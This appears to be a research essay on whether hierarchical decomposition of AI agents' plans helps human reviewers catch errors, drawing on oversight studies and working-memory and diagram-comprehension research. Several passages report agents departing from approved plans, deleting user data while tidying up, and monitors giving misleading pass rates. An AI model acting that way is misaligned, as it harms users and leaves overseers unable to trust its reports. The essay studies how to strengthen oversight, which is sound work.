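# Checking an AI System's Plans in Parts: Whether Hierarchical Decomposition Helps Human Reviewers or Hides Errors

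## What does it mean to check a plan in parts?

Hierarchical decomposition splits a plan into sub-tasks, and those into smaller sub-tasks, so that the plan forms a tree. Engineers and managers have long organised big jobs this way. AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a job and carries it out with software tools, often do the same with the goals people give them. People can also use the tree to supervise an agent. Someone without time to read a whole plan at once can read one sub-task at a time, or divide the sub-tasks among colleagues. It is uncertain whether the reviewer, the person who must decide if the plan or the finished work is acceptable, still understands the plan after reading it in pieces. Psychologists have studied how people understand nested structures, and AI safety researchers have designed procedures for checking work a piece at a time, but the two groups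 rarely cite each other.

The practical need to check plans in parts comes from the length of the jobs. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, tracks the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026).

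An agent's record of its work can be long even when the question is short. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, about half an hour of reading, to name the two cities. Programming can produce even more to review. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites a practitioner who went from producing a few hundred lines of code a week to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting coding agents.

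People respond to such volumes by reading less carefully. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them, and that users who face one approval request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this oversight saturation, which can persist for a long time before any particular failure slips through. Splitting the plan into parts is one obvious remedy.

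### A clinic changes its appointment system

Suppose an AI agent draws up a plan to move a clinic's appointments to new software. The plan has three levels: the overall goal, four boxes, and four steps in each box. The day count starts when the clinic reopens bookings.

| Box | Steps |
|---|---|
| 1. Back up | 1.1 Pause new bookings. 1.2 List every file that belongs to the old system. 1.3 Write a full backup to the spare disk. 1.4 Open the backup and compare it with the original. |
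| 2. Convert records | 2.1 Copy the appointments out of the old system. 2.2 Rewrite names, dates and appointment types in the new format. 2.3 Count the records before and after. 2.4 Correct by hand any record that failed to convert. |
| 3. Switch over | 3.1 Install the new software on the clinic's server in place of the old. 3.2 Load the converted records. 3.3 Reopen bookings (day zero). 3.4 If a fault appears within seven days, restore the old system from the backup. |
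| 4. Retire the old system | 4.1 On day one, take the old program's shortcuts off staff computers. 4.2 On day two, wipe the spare disk. 4.3 On day thirty, cancel the old licence. 4.4 On day thirty, file a record of the change. |

Each box looks correct on its own. Box 1 makes a backup and tests it. Box 3 lets the clinic return to the old system for a week, which is prudent. Box 4 clears patients' data off a loose disk, as a privacy officer would want. But clearing the disk also deletes the backup that step 3.4 relies on, so the backup is gone from day two. If the new software starts losing bookings on day five, the clinic can't go back to the old system.

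A reviewer can see the fault only by reading three steps together, each from a different box. Someone who reads boxes 3 and 4 learns about a backup and a disk but has no reason to connect them, because the backup's location appears only in step 1.3. Someone who reads boxes 1 and 4 can tell that the backup will last two days, but not that anybody needs it for seven. The fault also can't be traced to a single box, because the clinic could postpone the wipe to day eight, buy a second disk, or give up most of its week of protection, and each of these repairs changes a different box.

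A fault of this kind is a cross-part error, meaning that it lies in the relation between sub-tasks or levels that each look right alone. A local error is visible to someone who reads only the sub-task that contains it. For example, if step 2.2 swapped the day and the month, so that an appointment on 3 April became one on 4 March, a careful reader could catch the mistake from box 2 alone.

A reader can catch a cross-part error without opening every box if the interfaces are complete. An interface is the part of a sub-task's description that the rest of the plan relies on. It states what the sub-task needs, delivers and changes. A complete interface for box 1 would include "delivers a backup on the spare disk", for box 3 "needs the backup until day seven", and for box 4 "erases the spare disk on day two". A reader who compared those three lines would see the conflict, which would not be visible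 from the four titles alone.

The clinic is imaginary, but similar problems can occur in real work. Ryo, the lead researcher on a project at a computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork, described one that can arise when an agent passes data between two programming languages. Python numbers video frames from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. An agent that overlooks the difference shifts every label by one frame, so each description of a fruit fly's leg movement is attached to the wrong moment. Both files are correct by their own conventions, the code runs without error messages, and the plot looks plausible.

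*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) includes an example even closer to step 4.2. Its test set is drawn from real coding sessions in which users later objected to something the agent had done. In one, an agent tidying up at the end of a session deletes saved data that the user wanted to keep. Tidying up looks harmless by itself, and the reason to object is elsewhere in the record. The researchers note that evidence about such decisions is typically scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files.

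### Who reads what

"Checking in parts" can refer to several arrangements, and they fail for different reasons.

The clinic's manager might read the whole hierarchy herself, opening one box after another. She would then see every fact she needs. When she reaches step 4.2, she will catch the fault if she still remembers steps 1.3 and 3.4, or if something prompts her to turn back. She is limited by her patience and her working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep active and use at one moment.

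The clinic might instead give each box to a different specialist: a technician for the backup, a records clerk for the conversion, the software supplier for the switch and a privacy officer for the retirement. Even if all four are expert and diligent, they will all approve, because none of them has the facts that expose the fault. Better memories would not help. Somebody must then combine the four verdicts, and a natural choice is the weakest-link rule, which accepts the whole plan only if every piece is approved. Strict as that rule sounds, the clinic would still accept an unsafe plan by following it here.

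The weakest-link rule also requires someone to notice which pieces nobody judged. Ferris and Bonilla studied a healthcare practice whose operator, a person without formal software training, had coding agents build a platform for scheduling, payroll and other work, with more agents and automated monitors to check it. One report's pass rate included only checks that had returned a result, so it left out checks that never ran. Several backup monitors confirmed that intermediate events had occurred, but not that a usable backup existed. The case shows that favourable verdicts on the pieces can fail to support the conclusion people draw from them. It is a single case, which Ferris and Bonilla reconstructed from interviews and project records, and it cannot show how common such failures are.

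Third, one reviewer may read only a sample because there is no time for more. If she opens two of the clinic's four boxes at random, she has an even chance of opening box 2 and finding the scrambled date there. But she can't read all three of boxes 1, 3 and 4, because she opens only two.

Reviewers may sample without intending to. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about how they review the code an agent writes and how they approve the actions it asks to take, such as running a command or reading a file. Of the developers who said they carefully review most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. These results are self-reported, and the researchers did not intend the sample to be representative. A developer with these habits in effect inspects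 the code but skips some of the actions, and could miss a command that wipes a disk because its effect may never show up in the code.

Decomposed oversight is any procedure that splits the work, limits each human judgement to one piece and then combines the judgements. The four specialists do this, and so does the reviewer who samples boxes and extrapolates. The manager who reads the whole plan in nested form and gives one verdict on it does not, but she would if she signed off each box as she went and then only counted her signatures. Formal oversight protocols fix in advance who sees which piece. Everyday practice is looser. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who let agents review code for several rounds before looking at it themselves, because "agents and humans catch different types of errors." These developers divide the work by type of error rather than by part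 of the plan.

An experiment in which one person studies a nested diagram is directly relevant to the manager's situation, but it provides little evidence about the four specialists, whose difficulty would remain even if the diagram were perfect.

### Understanding, error finding and confidence

A plan can leave its reviewer better informed, more likely to find its errors, or just more at ease. Researchers measure each of these outcomes differently, and a way of arranging the plan that improves one may not change the others.

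A reviewer understands a plan if she can explain it and work out what follows from it. A test of understanding might ask what the clinic would do if the new software failed on day five. Finding errors means identifying the real faults without flagging sound steps. Confidence is how sure the reviewer feels of her verdict. Understanding and finding errors overlap, since a manager who worked through the day-five question would discover that the backup was missing. But a reviewer can do one without the other. A clerk who knows nothing about backups can spot a scrambled date, and a manager can clearly explain to her staff why the clinic keeps a backup for a week without noticing that it disappears on day two.

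Experienced users of coding agents worry about losing their understanding of the code, separately from bugs. In a survey of 21 such users for *Hedwig* (2026), a system for adjusting how much freedom an agent has, 13 named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern, and 12 named losing their understanding of the code. One developer quoted in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) said of code an agent had produced, "my understanding of it is very surface level." A developer with only that much understanding may still catch a bug by running the tests.

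Of speed, accuracy and confidence, confidence is the least reliable guide to the other two. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of people checking an agent that uses a web browser. The last study tested a new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It measured the display's effects with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Participants found errors faster (*g* = −0.65), but their accuracy hardly changed (*g* = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right (*g* = 0.85). The study had only twelve participants, so these effect sizes are rough, and a larger study could well revise them. But anyone who had measured only speed or only confidence would have judged the display a success.

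A tidy plan can inspire the same kind of trust before any work begins. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers sometimes treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. But an agent may also depart from its plan, so approving all sixteen of the clinic's steps would not guarantee that the agent carries them out as written.

### The case for splitting and the case against

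The case for decomposition rests on abstraction, which hides details that are irrelevant to the question at hand. Suppose a plan of 1,024 steps is divided into four parts, each of those into four more, and so on, for five levels below the overall goal. A reviewer who wants to know who can see patients' phone numbers during the move can find the relevant step by reading four labels at each level, twenty in all. In a flat plan, which lists every step on one level, she might have to search a thousand lines. Dividing the plan also lets a privacy officer check the privacy steps and a technician check the backups, and a reviewer can think carefully about each step when she sees only four at a time.

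Defenders of decomposition also argue that the agent in the clinic example put the boundaries in the wrong place. If it had grouped the steps that make, use and erase the backup into one box, the conflict would have been a local error that any attentive reader could find. They see the example as a reason to design better boxes and fuller interfaces.

The main argument against checking a plan in parts is fragmentation, the effort a reader spends moving between parts and putting them together mentally. Sixteen steps form 120 pairs. Only 24 of those are inside a box, and a reviewer who reads each box separately never checks the other 96. Most of the 96 don't matter, and a good split keeps related steps together. But whoever draws the boundaries has to know which steps are related, and the agent that drew them in the clinic's plan had overlooked the conflict. The agent also wrote the labels,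 and a reviewer worried about recovering from a failed switch has no reason to open a box labeled "Retire the old system".

Approval of one part of a plan may not last. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* felt they had to review all of the code again after each correction, because the agent might have changed several other places while fixing the one they had pointed out. After one part is corrected, a reviewer can safely keep an earlier approval of another part only if the correction didn't change that part or anything it depends on.

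Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found support for both sides in the same studies. Listing an agent's steps in enough detail to expose its errors overwhelmed people, while a summary of the overall process could hide errors in how the agent carried it out. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process.

Much of the disagreement is about how decomposition compares with reviewing a flat plan. A defender of decomposition can grant that grouping steps hides details but point out that few people would read a flat plan of a thousand steps to the end. A critic can reply that a reviewer who gives up halfway through a flat plan at least knows she has not finished checking it.

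## How much of a plan can a reviewer hold in mind at once?

A manager who reads the clinic's whole plan herself still has to keep its earlier steps in working memory. Designers of diagrams often cite memory research when they decide how many boxes to draw on one level, and they most often quote the numbers seven and four. Both numbers come from experiments in which people remembered digits, words and shapes, which is a very different task from reviewing a plan.

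### From seven items to four chunks

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller reviewed experiments on short-term memory in "The magical number seven, plus or minus two". People who hear a list of digits or words once can often repeat about seven of them. Miller suspected that the seven was a coincidence, as Cowan (2001) points out in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*. He was more interested in how people remember more by grouping items. The string FBICBSIBMIRS has twelve letters, too many for most people to repeat after one hearing. An American who spots FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS in it has only four things to remember. Each of these is a chunk, a set of items with strong links to one another in long-term memory and weak links to whatever else the person is thinking about.

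Grouping makes memory capacity hard to measure. Someone who recalls seven digits may have held seven chunks, or three chunks of two or three digits each. She may also have rehearsed some digits silently while attending to the rest. Cowan therefore drew on experiments that make grouping and rehearsal difficult, rather than on ordinary memory tests.

One way to do this is to overload people. In 1960 George Sperling flashed arrays of letters, such as three rows of four, for about a twentieth of a second. People could report about four letters, whatever the size or arrangement of the array. Cowan and colleagues later ran a similar test with sound. Adults played a rhyming game with pictures while trying to ignore a voice reading out digits. Occasionally the game stopped and they had to recall the digits. They put about 3.5 in the right position, however long the list was. When they listened attentively,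 they managed about 5.4 and scored higher on longer lists. The constant score for ignored digits is the important result, because a store of fixed size should yield the same number from a long list as from a short one.

Experimenters can also block rehearsal directly, by having people mutter "the, the, the" while a list plays. If the experimenter draws every list from the same few words, long-term memory also helps little, because the lists are hard to tell apart. Cowan found nine studies that combined these measures with spoken one-syllable words, and derived 17 estimates of capacity from them. All but one were between three and five items.

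Other evidence is less direct. People can tell almost instantly how many dots are on a screen if there are up to about four, but each dot beyond that adds much more time. When people list every fruit they can think of, they name them in bursts of about four. Across all these tasks, group averages ranged from about three to five chunks, and individuals ranged from two to six.

Such different tasks gave impressively similar results, but few of the experimenters measured chunks. Cowan mostly inferred from a task's design that each item was a single chunk, then took the similar results as support for the inference. Some results were also lower than expected. One study estimated the capacity for proverbs at 2.0, and another found that Chinese readers recalled only 2.7 character components that had no familiar spoken name. Cowan attributed the first result to the method of calculation. He attributed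 the second to visual similarity between the components, but called this explanation speculative.

### Is there a fixed number at all?

In *Dispelling the magic*, one of the commentaries published with Cowan's article, Taatgen accepted that people can hold only a few unrelated things in mind, but objected to using that limit to explain other findings. In Taatgen's view, the limit itself needs explaining and arises from how the mind interacts with its surroundings. If so, a different task could produce a different limit, and the limit of four found in memory experiments may not apply to reading a diagram.

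Another commentary, *The magic number four* (2001), pointed to a result from a task devised by Saul Sternberg, in which people memorise a short list and then say whether a given item was on it. Each additional item on the list slows their answers by the same amount. If people could hold three or four items in the focus of attention at once, as they seem to with a few dots, a third item should add almost no time. The commentary concluded that Cowan's theory would remain incomplete until it could explain this steady increase.

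The resource account, a more radical alternative, replaces slots with a supply of memory that a person divides among everything she is trying to remember. Each added item leaves less for the others, so she remembers all of them less precisely. Paul Bays and Masud Husain argued for this in 2008 from experiments in which people judged how an object had moved or turned since they last saw it. Their judgments became less precise as objects were added, well before the number reached four. Defenders of slots reply that someone with slots to spare can store the same object twice and so remember it more precisely. With that addition, the two theories lead to much the same predictions for small numbers of objects, which is partly why the dispute has lasted.

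In 2019 it was still an open question whether a memory is either present or absent, or varies continuously in strength. Oberauer, in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, fitted a statistical model of each kind to the same data. Participants had studied lists of words and then had to produce the word from one randomly chosen place. They made more mistakes with longer lists, but the mistake was usually a word from another place on the list and rarely a word that had not been on it. Under both models, longer lists damaged people's memory for which word went where but left their memory for the words themselves intact.

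Oberauer calls these temporary pairings bindings, and a plan contains many of them. By the time the manager reaches box 4, she may well remember that the plan mentioned a backup, a spare disk, day two and day seven. She is more likely to lose track of what happens to which thing on which day. The slot and resource accounts still have different implications for a designer. If memory has slots, the reader is fairly safe below a certain number of items. There is no such threshold if memory is a divisible resource, and fewer items are always better.

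### What experts put into a chunk

*Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) showed how much a chunk can hold when the person knows the subject. A chess master, a strong amateur (a "class A" player) and a beginner each looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory on an empty board. Most of the positions came from real games. For the others, the researchers scattered the same pieces at random.

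| Position | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle game, 24–26 pieces | about 16 correct | about 8 | about 4 |
| End game, 12–15 pieces | about 8 correct | about 7 | about 4 |
| Nine further positions, none in mid-exchange | 81% correct | 49% | 33% |

On the random boards, skill made no difference, and all three players placed fewer pieces than the beginner had placed on the real ones. The master evidently saw familiar groups of pieces where the beginner saw separate pieces, rather than having a better memory in general. The study had only one player at each level. Later experiments have found that strong players have a small, fairly reliable advantage even on random boards, though their advantage on real positions is far larger.

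Chase and Simon also timed the gap between one piece and the next as the players rebuilt each position, and treated a pause of two seconds or more as the boundary between two chunks. They proposed that short-term memory holds only a label for each chunk, which the player uses to fetch the contents from long-term memory in a fraction of a second.

Experts can stack such groups into levels. Cowan describes research on a man, S.F., who trained himself to repeat very long strings of digits. S.F. almost always grouped the digits in threes or fours, then combined those groups into larger ones. After some early trouble with combining five groups, he never combined more than four at a time. He could repeat many more digits this way, even though each group contained only a few units.

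K. Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch gave a broader explanation in 1995, which they called long-term working memory. A person who knows a field well has structures in long-term memory that new facts fit into, so one idea readily brings up many others. The facts are outside the focus of attention but easy to retrieve. In Cowan's example, a shopper who has forgotten one item on an unwritten list recalls that there were three fruits, notes that she already has apples and bananas, and asks herself what other fruit she is likely to need.

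A technician who has moved many clinics to new software probably has such a structure for "the backup we would restore from". It includes where the backup is and how long it must be kept, so the technician is likely to notice the danger in the words "wipe the spare disk". A manager who has never seen a migration reads the same words as a routine step. Even the technician's advantage may shrink if the agent arranges its plan in an unfamiliar way. The chess master in Chase and Simon's study complained of positions that looked "unreasonable", and had trouble making sense of a position in the middle of an exchange.

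### How many facts can a person relate at once?

To find an error that spans several parts of a plan, a reviewer must not only remember the steps but also judge how several facts affect each other. Halford, Phillips and colleagues proposed in 1998 that how hard a piece of reasoning is depends on how many variables a person has to relate in a single decision, and that people's capacity for this is limited.

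Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, tested the idea with statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. Suppose people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones. If the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake, two variables interact. If that difference in turn depends on whether the cake has icing, three variables interact. Nobody can understand a three-way interaction by looking at its variables one at a time or in pairs. The researchers chose such problems because they wanted a task that people could not break into smaller ones.

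The participants were 30 academics and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience with this sort of data. Each problem showed a bar graph and an incomplete written description, which participants had to complete to match the graph. So that harder problems did not simply contain more to read, the researchers compared, for example, one three-way interaction with a pair of two-way interactions that used the same number of bars.

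Accuracy and speed both dropped significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions. The researchers concluded that a structure with four variables is about the most that people can process. In a statement from the University of Queensland (2005), Halford said that more complex interactions are logically possible but "not cognitively manageable".

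Participants seemed to know they were struggling. The news summary *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005) reports that their confidence fell along with their accuracy, and that they made remarks such as "I kept losing information". This is better than the misplaced confidence that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found. Reviewers will probably notice when they lose track of a four-way comparison, but they get no such warning if they never think to make the comparison.

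The result comes from a small group and one unusual kind of puzzle. The puzzle's sentences become convoluted as variables are added, so some of the difficulty at five variables may come from the language. Still, the task is more like reviewing a plan than recalling digits is, and the participants had relevant training.

The limit probably doesn't explain by itself why the manager misses the clinic's fault. The fault involves only three facts, and unlike Halford's participants, she can take them in stages. She can work out from two of them when the backup disappears, then compare that with how long the clinic needs it. Most people would see the problem if the three steps were side by side. But sixteen steps form 560 possible groups of three, and she has no indication of which group to examine.

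The limit would matter more if the rules were more complicated. Suppose the safe day for wiping the disk depended on whether a second copy existed, whether that copy included bookings made since the switch, and what type of patient record was involved. A reviewer could then see every relevant line and still fail to work out whether the plan was safe.

Chunking can relieve this kind of load, but a person then has to unpack the chunk to reason about its parts. A driver can treat speed as one quantity, but to work out how a ten-minute delay affects her trip, she has to think about distance and time separately. Similarly, a reviewer who thinks of "the backup" as a single settled thing has more room for other facts but is less likely to ask which disk it is on.

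### From a list in memory to a diagram on a page

The finding that people can hold about four chunks in mind is not enough reason to draw about four boxes on each level of a plan, which is the shape of the clinic's plan. Cowan does say that the limit applies within a single level of analysis, so attention can move between levels and cover much more than four items in all. But Cowan has in mind levels that people have built in their own memories, as when someone recalls common fruits, then berries, then melons, whereas the clinic's manager has to use groups that an AI agent made up.

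When someone else has grouped a plan's steps into a box, a reader can't treat the box as a chunk until she has learned what is inside. In Chase and Simon's terms, "Retire the old system" is a label, and when the manager first reads it, she has no matching chunk in long-term memory to recall. She has to open the box and learn the steps. Cowan argues that when people form a new chunk on the spot, they must hold all its parts in attention together, so a new chunk can join only about four items. A box with four unfamiliar steps might therefore be easier to absorb as a unit than a box with twelve. But the steps in a sensible plan are related, and a reader who already knows that people test a backup after making it has fewer new connections to learn.

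A reviewer can also look back at the page instead of holding all of it in mind. Cowan excluded experiments in which the display stays visible while people answer, because they can look again and refill their attention as often as they like. Someone reading a diagram can do the same. She can take in thirty boxes a few at a time, so the number she can hold in mind does not limit the number that can usefully be on the page.

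Keeping everything visible does not remove the difficulty of relating facts, however. Some psychological tasks measure how well people build new structures from given elements. According to *What is working memory capacity, and how can we measure it?* (2013), scores on these tasks correlate closely with scores on ordinary working memory tests and predict reasoning ability very well, even in versions where all the information stays visible and there is nothing to memorise. Halford's participants could also look at their graphs.

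Cowan also left out tasks in which people must store and process items at the same time, such as comparing each item in a stream with the one that came three earlier. People find that hard even though it involves only three items. A reviewer who checks each step against earlier ones as she reads is doing something similar, so Cowan's estimate of four items may be too high for her in this respect and far too low in another.

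Good recall also doesn't guarantee a good review. A person succeeds in a memory experiment by recalling the items, but the manager could recite all sixteen steps in order and still not notice that two of them conflict. We need experiments with diagrams, rather than counts of chunks, to find out whether readers understand a nested diagram better than a flat one.

### Rules for the size of a diagram

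Modellers have nonetheless had to decide how many elements a diagram should contain. IDEF0, a method for drawing an organisation's activities as nested boxes that became a US federal standard in 1993, allows three to six boxes on each diagram below the top one. The usual reasoning is practical. A maximum of six forces the modeller to add levels when a subject is complicated, and a minimum of three ensures that opening a box reveals enough detail to be useful. Other guides to modelling business processes recommend 5 to 7 elements, or 5 to 15. The first range resembles Miller's seven, which Miller did not regard as a firm limit even for memory, and the second is too wide to have come from a memory experiment.

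The loosest rule has the best evidence behind it. In 2010, Jan Mendling, Hajo Reijers and Wil van der Aalst advised modellers to split any process model with more than 50 elements. They relied on statistical studies of existing models, in which the chance of a formal error, such as a process that can get stuck, rose above one half at about that size. These studies covered mistakes that modellers made while drawing, and a reader's mistakes could follow a different pattern. Large models also tend to describe complicated processes, which would be easy to get wrong in any format. The correlation does not show that splitting a model removes its errors or helps anyone see them.

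A better argument for small groups concerns search time. Cowan reports that Dirlam calculated in 1972 which group size makes an item in a hierarchy quickest to find. Suppose a plan has *N* steps, with *b* choices at every level, and the searcher reads labels in random order until she reaches the right one. On average she reads (*b* + 1)/2 labels per level, and there are ln *N* / ln *b* levels. The product of these, the average total she reads, is smallest when *b* ln *b* = *b* + 1, which gives *b* ≈ 3.59 whatever the size of the plan.

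For a plan of 1,024 steps, the calculation works out as follows.

| Choices at each level | Levels | Labels read on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 15 |
| 4 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 32 | 2 | 33 |
| 1,024 (flat plan) | 1 | 512.5 |

The exact number of choices per level matters little near the optimum. By the same formula, six choices require about 9% more reading than the optimum, seven about 14% more, and fifteen about 65% more. IDEF0's range of three to six therefore suits finding things, whatever its origin.

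Very small plans gain nothing from a hierarchy. Cowan also describes MacGregor's 1987 work comparing one level with two. A searcher who stops when she finds her item reads an average of 2.5 labels in a flat list of four, but 3.0 if the list is split into two pairs. With eight items, splitting the list in two reduces the average from 4.5 labels to 4.0. The break-even point is just under six items, or four if she always reads every label at a level before choosing.

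These calculations assume that the searcher knows what she is looking for and will recognise the right label, like a privacy officer looking for the step that handles phone numbers. But a reviewer looking for a conflict that nobody has described to her has no target to compare with the labels, and the conflict may not be under any one of them. The backup in the clinic's plan still disappears on day two, even though the plan's four boxes of four steps satisfy IDEF0's limits, come close to Dirlam's optimum and keep the plan far below 50 elements.

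## Do people understand nested diagrams better than flat ones?

Researchers who study business processes have compared nested and flat diagrams. They draw the same process, such as how a company handles complaints, in both forms. In the nested version, a single box, called a sub-process, stands for several activities, and the reader has to look inside it to see them. Each person answers questions about one version, and the researchers compare the scores.

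Early experiments gave conflicting results. Zugal, Pinggera and colleagues reviewed them in *Assessing the impact of hierarchy on model understandability* (2012) and noted that in some, readers had understood the nested version less well. They proposed that nesting has two opposite effects, abstraction and fragmentation, and that the balance between them depends on the diagram and on what the reader wants to know.

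### One hierarchy, two questions

Zugal, Soffer and colleagues (2013), in *Investigating expressiveness and understandability of hierarchy in declarative business process models*, use a diagram of how researchers write a scientific paper as an example. The diagram shows activities and the rules that restrict them, rather than a chain of steps joined by arrows. A rule might require an activity to happen at least once, or forbid it from following some other activity. In the nested version, "Submit paper" and "Revise paper" are boxes that contain further activities.

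Suppose a reader wants to know whether the authors must finish writing before the paper can be accepted. The hierarchy reduces her work in this case, because she needs to look at only three activities and three rules, all on the top level. In the flat version she has to consider four activities and six rules, because the details of submission lie between the two events.

The same hierarchy makes it harder for her to tell whether the authors can still work on the revision after acceptance. In the flat version, one rule links these two activities directly and forbids this. In the nested version, the rule links acceptance to the box "Revise paper", which contains "Work on revision". She has to find the activity, go back to the top level, notice the rule there and realise that it covers everything in the box.

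A second benefit of abstraction is that the names of the boxes can show the overall shape of a process, in this case that authors keep reworking a paper until somebody accepts it. A reader of the flat version has to group the activities herself to see this. But fragmentation also strains memory, since the reader may forget the first piece while she looks for the next. Psychologists call the cost of dividing attention in this way the split-attention effect.

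Likewise, the box titles in the clinic's plan show that the backup comes before the switch, but not whether the backup will still exist on day five.

This account also predicts that the effect of nesting depends on the diagram's size. A small diagram has few details to hide, so hiding them saves the reader little effort, but she still has to move between levels. Nesting should therefore help little in small diagrams, and may make them harder to understand.

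### Nine readers think aloud

Zugal, Soffer and their co-authors tested the account in 2012 with nine people from universities, each with at least two and a half years of process modelling experience. Each person worked through four real-world processes, two flat and two nested, and answered eight questions about each process with yes, no or don't know. Half of the questions were ones that hiding information should make easier, and the other half required the reader to combine information from two levels. Participants thought aloud and rated the mental effort of every question on a seven-point scale.

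People gave 140 correct answers out of 144 about flat diagrams (97.2%) and 133 out of 144 about nested ones (92.3%). The table below separates the two kinds of question. An effort of 1.00 is that person's average, and *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the format had no effect.

| Kind of question | Measure | Flat | Nested | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding should help | Effort | 1.05 | 0.98 | 0.043 |
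| Hiding should help | Correct answers | 99% | 96% | 0.30 |
| Reader must combine levels | Effort | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.043 |
| Reader must combine levels | Correct answers | 96% | 89% | 0.12 |

The effort ratings moved in the directions the account predicts, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. For every process, in both formats, the average efforts for the two kinds of question add up to 2.00. This implies that Zugal and colleagues divided each rating by the same person's average for the same diagram. On such a scale, one kind of question can become relatively easier only if the other becomes relatively harder, so the two values of 0.043 are a single result. Nesting changed which questions felt harder within a diagram, but the scale could not show whether it made all of them harder.

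The same arithmetic affects another of their findings. When they pooled all the questions, flat and nested diagrams required the same effort (1.00 each, *p* = 1.00), but on this scale the pooled averages had to be equal. Their warning that researchers who mix the two kinds of question may miss real effects is still sensible.

Accuracy doesn't have this problem, but people made so few mistakes that a real difference would have been hard to detect. Zugal and colleagues traced four of the eleven errors on nested diagrams to the hierarchy and four to combining several rules, which also caused errors on flat diagrams. The other three came from gaps in knowledge or an ambiguous question.

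A reviewer could easily make one of the errors. A diagram of a software team's work had a box for writing and testing code, which had to come before a box for working on the live software. Participants had to say whether "Write code" must happen before "Merge fix", an activity in the later box. One participant found both activities, saw the order of the boxes and agreed. But only the tests were compulsory in the earlier box, so the team could merge a fix without writing any code. The order of two boxes doesn't mean that every activity in the first must happen before those in the second. This participant answered 29 of 32 questions correctly, so the error probably wasn't due to carelessness.

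Before the questions, participants described what each process was for, and the size of the diagram seemed to affect which version made this easier. For the two larger processes, with 23 activities each, the description took 1.93 times the effort of an average question in the flat version and 1.55 times in the nested one. For the two smaller processes, with 8 and 11 activities, the flat version took less effort (1.43 times, against 1.72 for the nested one). The account predicts this pattern, but the evidence comes from only nine people and four diagrams, and Zugal and colleagues did not test whether the reversal was statistically significant.

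The descriptions also gave the clearest sign that box names reveal a pattern. One process came from an electronics company whose staff supervised apprentices, checked incoming goods and dealt with complaints. Everyone noticed these three strands of work, but people with the nested version first mentioned them 17% of the way through their descriptions, on average, compared with 62% for people with the flat version. The other three processes showed no such effect.

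Some readers of flat diagrams reduced the clutter themselves, though. They covered the irrelevant part of the sheet with a hand or highlighted the part they needed, much as readers of nested diagrams put aside the sheets they didn't need. A person with a flat diagram and a specific question can create some abstraction for herself, and she can choose what to hide after she knows the question, while the person who draws a nested diagram has to choose beforehand.

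### Two larger experiments disagree

Four processes with at most 23 activities are a weak test of a method meant for large ones. In 2008 Hajo Reijers and Jan Mendling reported an experiment with 28 consultants and two real processes of 105 and 120 tasks. Nesting improved the consultants' understanding of only one process, and the benefit appeared on questions they could answer within a single sub-process. Reijers and Mendling suggested that nesting helped there because that process had more sub-processes. But the two processes could have differed in many other ways, so the experiment can't isolate the reason.

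Turetken, Dikici and colleagues (2019), in *The Influence of Using Collapsed Sub-processes and Groups on the Understandability*, tested 200 people. Sixty worked for the multinational company whose processes they were reading about, and 140 were graduate students near the end of a course on process management. The two processes had 47 and 46 activities, in 15 and 14 sub-processes. The researchers drew each of them in three ways:

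- The flat view showed every activity in one diagram.
- The grouped view was the same diagram with a labelled frame around each set of related activities.
- The separate view had closed boxes on the main diagram, and readers found the contents on other sheets of paper or in a pop-up window on a computer.

Each person read both processes, in two different views, and answered nine multiple-choice questions about each. Three questions needed only the top level of the nested version, three needed only the inside of one sub-process, and three needed both. One of the last three asked who would receive a certain report after staff had carried out the planned actions.

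| View | Correct answers out of 9 | Correct answers per hour | Perceived ease (4 to 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 5.59 | 44.5 | 21.05 |
| Grouped | 5.48 | 41.4 | 20.16 |
| Separate | 5.17 | 46.1 | 19.10 |
| *p* for the difference | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.01 |

People found the flat view significantly easier than the separate one, but overall scores did not differ significantly. Turetken and colleagues also compared scores on each type of question. People with the separate view did worse than people with either of the other views on questions about the inside of one sub-process (*p* = 0.01). The view made no significant difference on questions about the top level (*p* = 0.27) or questions that needed both levels (*p* = 0.69). The article doesn't give average scores for each type, so it is unclear how much worse people with the separate view did, but the total scores differ by less than half a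 question.

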